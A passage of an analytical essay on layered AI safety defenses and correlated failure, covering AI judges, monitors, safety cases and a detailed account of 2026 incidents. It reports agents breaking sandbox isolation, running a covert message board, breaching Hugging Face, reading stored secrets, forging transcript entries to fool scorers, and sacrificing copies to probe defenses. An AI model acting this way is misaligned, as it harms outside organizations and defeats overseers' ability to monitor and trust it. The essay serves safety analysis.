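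*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five AI coding systems in three programming languages. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 of the million cases, but they did so on 429. Many of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

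Majority voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. Voting removed most mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two of the three shared. Ron and colleagues conclude that redundancy is worthwhile even when failures are correlated. This is also a fair argument for superdefense, but it does not justify using the product rule.

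Studies of language models have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

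*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers and corrected for agreement by chance. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model. If these trends continue, developers will find it harder to get an independent second opinion just when people can no longer judge the work themselves.

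Choosing models that are really different can reduce the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by measuring how well their outputs compressed together, which indicates how much structure they share. Errors overlapped more than chance would produce even in the most different pairs, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Adding models without regard to their errors can make the combined result worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%.

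All these studies measured honest mistakes, mostly on questions with a known answer. Yang's experiment is closer to superdefense because it tested safeguards that approve or block an AI agent's actions. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched dangerous patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

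| Pair of safeguards | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers. Under the stricter of two ways of counting misses, any two judges were equivalent to only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and four judges to 1.65. The rules combined with one judge were equivalent to about two. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same company.

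If four layers each failed 10% of the time and their failures overlapped as much as the four judges' did, all four would fail together about 2% of the time, 200 times the product rule's estimate. The layers of superdefense are more varied than four AI judges, so their failures may overlap less. But nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the safeguards, and he warns that an attacker who knew the fixed rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar area, cloud computing. Even there, Yang detected no clear link between the rules and the judges, but he could not prove that they were independent.

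### An adversary that looks for the gap

All these calculations treat failure as partly a matter of luck. People often picture defense in depth as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up, but a hostile superintelligence would deliberately look for those holes.

Suppose a model can think of 100,000 plans for doing harm, and each of four independent layers would let through a tenth of them. About ten plans would get past all four. A model that chose a plan at random would almost certainly fail, but one that could predict each layer's response would choose one of the ten and would need only one attempt. The product rule gives the share of plans that would work, but the developer needs to know whether the model can find one.

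The model might do this search internally, without triggering an alarm. If its monitor came from the same model family, the model could start by testing whether it would notice the plan itself, to predict whether the monitor would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say in advance how it would win. If they are right, a capable enough system would get past any number of layers, and estimating the chance of joint failure would be pointless.

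One reply is that superdefense is meant only for early superintelligence, which might still be poor at predicting what a security team will do. An early system also could not practice against the real defenses without risking discovery. This reply holds if the developer can tell when the early period ends. If the chance that the model is beyond reach rose from 10% to 50% in the earlier example, the chance of joint failure would rise from 4.5% to about 23%, even though each layer might still pass its old tests.

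The layers also take different skills to defeat, so one superhuman skill may not be enough. A model's plan has to cross a network boundary, look innocent to the monitors and work without the knowledge left out of its training. Persuasion is the skill most likely to defeat several layers at once, because one employee who trusted the model could carry out a disk, dismiss an alarm and bring in unfiltered journals.

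Finally, a layer that eventually fails can still help by slowing the model down or warning people. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that detection matters more than prevention. He was writing mainly about people who misuse AI, who have to get past a model's refusals only once to get a dangerous answer but have to avoid detection with every question. The same could apply to a misaligned model. If an escape took ten steps, each with an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, the model would complete all ten unnoticed only 11% of the time.

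That calculation also assumes independence. A model that understood its monitor well might hide all ten steps as easily as one. A warning helps only if people act on it in time, and sabotage may give none until the developer has already used the false results.

Barak adds that the harm a misaligned superintelligence can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He compares it to North Korea, which with its present weapons could perhaps have ruled the world 200 years ago but is now a poor and isolated state. In a world with many superintelligences, aligned ones could hold a misaligned one in check. This is less reassuring early on, when one company may have the only superintelligence and the AIs defending against it may be copies of the same model, with the same flaw.

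The adversary objection therefore seems decisive against relying on these layers for a vastly superhuman system, but not for an early one. Developers can still make it harder for an early system to find a way through every layer by reducing the number of weaknesses that all the layers share.

### How to make the layers fail less alike

A developer could reduce the correlation between layers in five steps.

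1. Take one route to harm at a time, and list everything that each layer on that route depends on. The list should include the model family behind every AI checker, the authors of the code, the administrators, the logs and the power supply. Anything that appears under two layers is a possible common cause.

2. Replace shared dependencies with different mechanisms. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different things and use different technologies, signal paths and power sources. For weight theft, one monitor could read the model's reasoning while a simple hardware counter measured how much data left the building. A second AI monitor would add less, and the developer should choose it for having different errors, not merely a different maker. The new mechanism also has to be good at its job, since an independent barrier that usually fails, or acts too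 late, is little use.

3. Give the layers to separate teams. Nobody should be able to switch off two layers alone, and the model should not write or review the code of its own monitors. Separate teams make it harder for one corrupt or mistaken person to defeat everything. They will not prevent every shared mistake, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same errors without ever speaking to one another.

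4. Test each layer as if the others had already failed. Testers of the network should start with a hostile model that has inside access and no monitor watching, much as AISI did in Zero Energy. Testers of the monitor should assume that the model has read the monitor's code and can practice against a copy. Testers of a capability limit should give the model the internet and further training.

5. Run every test attack against all the layers that cover its route, even after one of them has stopped it, and record which of the others would also have stopped it. If two layers each miss 100 attacks out of 1,000, they should both miss about ten of the same attacks if they are independent. If they both miss 50, they share a weakness. The developer should then spend money on whatever catches those 50. In Yang's experiment, additional rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%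 but caught nothing that every group of three judges had missed.

The safety case should state the assumed chance that the model is too capable for any layer to stop reliably, because that number largely determines the estimated chance of joint failure. With the failure rates in the earlier example, a developer who claimed that joint failure was less likely than 1 in 1,000 would have to show that the chance of the model being that capable was below about 1 in 450.

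Testing alone cannot justify a very low estimate of the chance of joint failure. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reached this conclusion for such software. They found that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Even to be 95% confident that the chance of joint failure is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to run about 30,000 realistic attacks without any getting through. The attacks would also have to come from a model as capable as the one the layers are meant to contain, which the developer won't have until it has trained that model.

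## What the breaches of 2026 show about joint failure

Nobody can test the layers against a model that doesn't exist yet, but in 2026 existing models broke out of several tests without being asked to. The best documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's account. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research.

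### Two months of warnings

The breach began in ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block harmful hacking. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal package server that fetched software from outside.

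Agents had been misusing that server since the spring. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unsanctioned message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

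On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff decided the run did not have to stop. It continued until July 4, when the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the server. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and fixed the flaws they had found. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

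OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server.

### From a message board to a break-in

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Many had an impossible task because the flaw they were supposed to use could not produce a working attack. On the evening of July 8, one of these agents noticed traces of other agents on the package server and left a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They set up mailboxes, assigned one another work and vetoed risky plans. Some eventually signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

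Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its secret answers, and could have passed by submitting them. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answers, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, and some thought Hugging Face might hold information about how it worked.

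On July 10, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal information, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from one compromised component to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part, and they copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also reached beyond Hugging Face, although reports differ on how far. Fortune reported that they hacked four other services, while OpenAI described limited use of four outside accounts, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

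### Who noticed

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, and all 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but they do not know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

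OpenAI found out because its agents also attacked OpenAI. Its security tool flagged unusual activity on the package server at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to suppress the tool's alerts.

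On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognize its own agents, and none of its safeguards stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agents had learned in training

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that rewards had reinforced the kind of behavior seen in July. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time stamp and earned the reward. Such probing became more common over the part of training that OpenAI examined, and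 agents became much more likely to share data through channels they were not supposed to use.

The earlier hole in the isolation probably contributed. According to OpenAI's report, the agents that rebuilt the message board on July 8 came from a model that had trained while the old board and its route to the internet were available. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned. The weakness in isolation had therefore damaged training as well, and that damage remained after OpenAI repaired the isolation. A safety case that treated the two layers as independent would have missed this.

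### Other incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access. If the actions had been spread randomly across the runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one. The clustering could mean that some tasks provoked more misbehavior, or that one forbidden step led to the next. Either way, developers should expect a model that has broken one rule to be more likely than average to break another.

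Cases involving Meta's and Google's models occurred in tests run by Irregular, the contractor whose exercises for OpenAI had stayed online by mistake. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said the incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face breach.

The table lists what happened at OpenAI over the summer as three events because each ended for a different reason. "Dropped" means developers no longer followed Aschenbrenner's advice to delay outcome-based training.

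| Incident | Isolation | Monitoring | Capability limits on hacking | Training restrictions | What ended it or revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, June 26 to July 5 | Failed | Raised an alert, but staff let the run continue | None | Dropped | The server went down |
| Hugging Face breach, July 8 to 13 | Failed | Misalignment monitors not switched on | None | Dropped | Many runs stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
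| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | Failed | Raised an alert that led to action | None | Dropped | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 30 | Misconfigured | Did not prevent the break-ins | None | Dropped | Anthropic searched its transcripts |
| AISI's 122 runs | Live internet access | Did not prevent the actions | None known | Dropped | AISI examined the runs |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI, Meta and Google models | Left online by mistake in OpenAI's case | Unclear | None known | Dropped | Unclear |

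### How four layers became one

These incidents did not test four working layers. In the Hugging Face breach, two layers were missing and OpenAI had not extended its misalignment monitors to the tests, so almost everything depended on isolation. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs.

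In a safety case that uses the earlier illustrative failure rate of 10% per layer, losing three of the four layers would make joint failure a thousand times more likely. This figure doesn't account for weaknesses the layers may share.

Each gap had a reason. A test of hacking ability is useless if the model has lost that ability or a classifier blocks every attempt. A developer that removes those safeguards needs stronger isolation and monitoring to compensate, but OpenAI ran these tests with less monitoring than it used elsewhere.

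The isolation was less layered than it appeared. On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took control of the virtual machines around them. OpenAI's network controls then blocked one of them from the internet, so it went through the package server instead. Every sandbox could reach that server, which provided a way around the other barriers. Irregular may be a similar weak point for the whole industry, since a single mistake in a contractor's setup can expose the models of several companies.

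### Copies that helped one another

The product rule also fails when the attackers cooperate. At least 20,000 agents were running, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were no more than 3.5% of them. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. If they had joined the attack independently at that 3.5% rate, about 19 would have taken part, but at least 480 did, which is more than 90%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the board's influence, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the board. Still, once a few agents had found a way in, hundreds of others followed within hours.

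The agents also took risks for one another. In one project they tried to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. No agent could observe this directly because its run ended when it submitted. Some left behind programs that would report to the board once the scorer started. Others tried to crash their own practice targets to see what would replace them, knowing that this would probably ruin their chances of passing. Agents with long runs ahead of them recruited others that had almost used up their computing budgets, and one told a volunteer to proceed only if it would "accept permadeath".

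This weakens one reply to the adversary objection, that an early system could not practice against real defenses without risking discovery. A single agent might lose everything if caught, but a group can sacrifice one copy to learn how a defense works. The agents at OpenAI practiced against the package server for weeks, and the run continued after staff noticed them in June.

Agents could even benefit from others that had already stopped. On July 19, agents using another internal model found keys and code left behind by earlier attackers and used them to regain administrator control of the package server. Developers would miss this kind of failure if they tested one copy at a time, each in a clean environment.

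### Alerts without a response

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some early signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI claims that its new monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in, but that alert could have prevented the breach only if somebody had responded to it. In June, the responders had an alert, the name of the test and evidence of the message board, and still let the agents continue.

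A safety case should therefore estimate separately the chance that a monitor notices an attack and the chance that someone then stops it in time. If each is 90%, the attack is stopped in time 81% of the time. OpenAI's new rules address the response to alerts by requiring staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, staff might have stopped the agents more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets on July 19.

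Detection improved. OpenAI took more than 11 days to raise the alert that exposed the agents after they first reached the internet on July 8, but it flagged the September 20 escape within 15 minutes.

### The milder reading

These incidents were arguably less alarming than they sound. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. No reported case involved a model escaping permanently.

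Most agents also stayed within bounds. AISI saw no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, and the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were at most 6% of those running. Some agents on the board showed restraint. When one proposed emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Another agent recognized the Hugging Face attack as malicious and refused to take part.

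The agents also worked under conditions that customers' agents do not face. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the breach, giving the model the instructions and software used in the company's commercial products made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside its task. A second model that reviewed risky actions before they ran would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI's report describes the breach as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

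The conditions were not so rare, however. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. In a cluster of automated AI researchers, many persistent copies would also work together on hard problems, some of them probably impossible. Such a cluster would resemble OpenAI's research environment more than a customer's account.

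The milder reading seems right about malice. Wijk and colleagues classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But the layers of superdefense have to contain a model whatever its motives. Many of these agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, yet they rarely stopped. None alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

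### What a model that hid its intent would change

The agents were easy to study because they hid so little from people. They wrote their plans in their chains of thought, discussed them on a shared server and generated enough traffic to bring it down. They did try to avoid automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they aimed to evade humans. A more capable model with a long-term goal would have reason to avoid leaving such evidence. It might make one connection a week and write nothing incriminating, so the July alerts are poor evidence about whether monitors would catch it.

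The known incidents are also only the ones that somebody noticed, often because the agents were conspicuous or left complete records. Their number is a minimum for how often models break out, and it is little help in estimating how often a careful model would succeed.

Agents also developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another, in order to fool a scorer they imagined. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained such false entries. The investigators found only small, obvious trials but could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different runs or different logs, but a company that relies on transcripts as evidence would need to resolve the discrepancy.

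The investigation was itself vulnerable to common-cause failure because it relied on one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used agents built on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, the reviewer failed to make clear that an attacker had deliberately given malicious code an innocent description. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected one. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

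The investigation's scope excluded some important questions, including how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to determine whether agents would have done something worse, and whether a developer's fixes address the root causes. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

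None of the incidents directly tested whether a model would secretly corrupt safety research, the route to harm that superdefense covers least well. But the agents' efforts to fool the scorer came close in one respect. They tried to make a false result look honestly earned, and were prepared to alter the record to make it convincing. An automated researcher would not need internet access to do the same to an alignment experiment.

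## Deciding when to tighten, relax or stop

Aschenbrenner argues that developers should remove layers of defense only as they gain confidence in alignment, and should use the time those layers provide to gain it. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that before each advance equivalent to ten times more computing power, developers need "extremely high confidence" that their alignment methods will still work afterwards.

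Aschenbrenner expects about five such gains in a year or less, so a developer would face a decision at least every ten weeks or so. If its mistakes were independent, a developer with a 95% chance of getting each decision right would get all five right 77% of the time. It would need a 99% chance on each to get all five right 95% of the time. Aschenbrenner wants people to take the decision to approve each new generation as seriously as one to launch a military operation.

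### Setting the conditions in advance

A developer should define "confidence" before it has a finished model it wants to use, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has. In 2023, the UK government similarly advised AI companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting in the policies of leading companies.

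OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools.

In November, OpenAI described three stages of access: research in sandboxes, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. In the second stage, staff can let a model use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. From then on, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, with monitoring throughout. This broadly follows Aschenbrenner's rule, but it depends heavily on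 what the company learned about the model during training.

A developer could turn the rule into a procedure by writing down conditions like these for each stage:

| Access the model would gain | Evidence required first | What would end the access |
|---|---|---|
| More training, offline | Attackers using a recent copy of the model cannot break out, and monitors catch a stated share of planted misbehavior | An escape, or a serious alert that staff cannot quickly explain |
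| Use by staff, with internet access | Outsiders have measured the monitors' coverage, and investigators have explained every serious alert from training | An attempt to cross a forbidden boundary, even if it fails |
| Use outside the company | A stated period of staff use without serious misbehavior | Monitors' catch rate falls below a stated level |

The procedure also has to name the people who decide. Relaxing a layer should require several of them to agree, but any one of them should be able to order a halt. Halting by mistake is safer than relaxing a layer by mistake, and the person ordering a halt may have only minutes to act.

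*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI built to carry out orders to stop. Every research job has its own ID, and whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks every request. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian report, adds that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

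The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In 35 seconds, a 10-gigabit link could carry about 4% of a trillion-parameter model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that the job's other processes may keep running after the model has stopped. If a model had already started a program to copy its weights, that program might continue until something else stopped it. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has used the system.

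### What OpenAI asks of a safety case

A safety case would bring the conditions and the evidence together in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a given context. This matters for superdefense because a good argument for running a model offline does little to show that it is safe to run with internet access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer would also have to explain why training the model is safe enough.

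OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to do as rigorously for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

The Indian Express describes the technical requirements. For alignment training, developers should have both AI agents and people review the training data, so that training does not reward cheating. For containment, they should test their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, including its store of saved web pages, by having checkpoints attack them. Checkpoints are copies of the model saved partway through the same training run. Nobody can test a defense against a model that doesn't exist yet, but a late checkpoint is nearly as capable as the finished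 model, so using one partly solves this problem. Having a model attack its own containment before the developer trusts it is risky, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis first.

Under the guidelines, a live monitoring system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, even if that means more false alarms. It should be able to page someone on call and automatically pause the run before any harm occurs.

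Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* outlines the rest of the guidelines, which concern people. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a run. Staff record their dissents, including in "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and explain why. The company has to be able to pause the run or return to an earlier version of the model, and to respond more strongly to more serious incidents.

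Mowshowitz would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff. He would count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. That seems right, since a blocked attempt gives the developer a warning before any harm is done. He calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

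The guidelines cover only training. Most of the relaxing happens later, when staff and then customers start to use the model, and OpenAI has published much less about the evidence its reviews require at those stages. The people who approve a training run all work for the company that wants to train the model. According to OpenAI's November account, an internal advisory group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that management had the final say.

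### Evidence about a model that recognizes tests

Passing a test is weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned model would probably pass it too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is secretly misaligned. An aligned model would always pass the developer's tests, and a misaligned one would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognizes them and behaves well. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls only to 9.1%. If the tests were realistic enough that a misaligned model would pass just 20% of the time, passing would reduce the chance to 2.2%.

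OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often a model recognizes a test, and to set thresholds that block further progress. But developers mostly rely on a model's chain of thought to tell whether it has recognized a test. A model that stopped writing down its suspicions would appear to have improved and could get past the threshold.

Apollo Research, one of the four outside groups OpenAI brought in that November, is trying to get better evidence. According to Mowshowitz, it will assess four claims:

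- training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions;
- demanding tests and simulated attacks do not provoke it;
- models have not attempted it while staff were using them;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If a model can recognize tests, the evidence for the second claim is weaker. Records of real work are better evidence, because real work looks less like a test, but they support the third claim only if the fourth is also true. If the fourth is false, a clean record might mean only that the monitors missed the attempts. Even a monitor that missed nothing could not show what a model waiting for an opportunity would do once it had one. An auditor can check the first claim without the model's cooperation by inspecting the training environments and graders. However, a model can generalize from harmless-looking training in unexpected ways.

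On Aschenbrenner's timetable, a model could improve tenfold more than once during Apollo's four months at OpenAI, so the report might describe a system the company had already replaced.

Access is another limit. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. A regulator reading such a report might not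 be able to check those conclusions.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted or held back work several times in 2026. The table compares four of those decisions.

| Decision | Length | Stated reason | Condition for going ahead | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, announced August 18 | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
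| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The same | Smaller runs to study the model's behavior, test the safeguards and give more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| Pause in training and testing the most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A model in training reached the internet | Security repairs, attacks by OpenAI's own agents, and better monitoring and shutdown systems | OpenAI |
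| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled | More deception than GPT-6 Astra, and actions beyond its authority | None for this version, though OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further | OpenAI |

OpenAI's August post doesn't say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart the large run. The company's *Path to Astra* gives the restart date, ten days after the post. Outsiders can therefore confirm that OpenAI waited before restarting the run, but not that it waited for a standard it had set beforehand.

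The 11-day pause produced more evidence, because OpenAI had its own agents look for escape routes. The company fixed what the agents found before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The summary of METR and Redwood Research's summer review came out three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

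By contrast, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra without an incident forcing it to. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest about what it had done, pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI found these problems in testing before release and acted on them, as a safety case would require. But it gave up relatively little by canceling the model. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as normal business, since users would not have liked the model.

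The closest match to the procedure Aschenbrenner's rule implies was an earlier and smaller case, in which OpenAI paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. Besides adding monitoring, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests, improved the model's alignment and gave users more control. It then restored only limited access.

After its models broke into outside organizations, Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had already frozen changes to its training environments in April. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

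Most of these halts followed an incident or an alarming result, and lasted days or weeks. That may be long enough to repair a network, but it is probably too short to establish whether a model has hidden goals. In each of its cases, OpenAI wanted to continue and also decided when it was safe to do so.

### Pressure that loosens every layer

A company that halts loses ground to rivals that don't. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz observed that this left Anthropic in a strong position and suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next large models.

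Company policies allow for competitive pressure. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

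Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The policy still includes regular risk reports and gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a chance to veto large advances in capability. But Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. The new condition also removes the pledge in a close race, when superdefense would need it most because companies are most tempted to skip precautions.

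Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but says it doesn't always.

Military demand could be harder to resist than customer demand. Aschenbrenner expects governments to build these systems into their armed forces within a few years, because refusing would mean "complete dominance by adversaries". A general cannot use a system in the field if it stays behind an air gap, and may not want to wait for a safety review.

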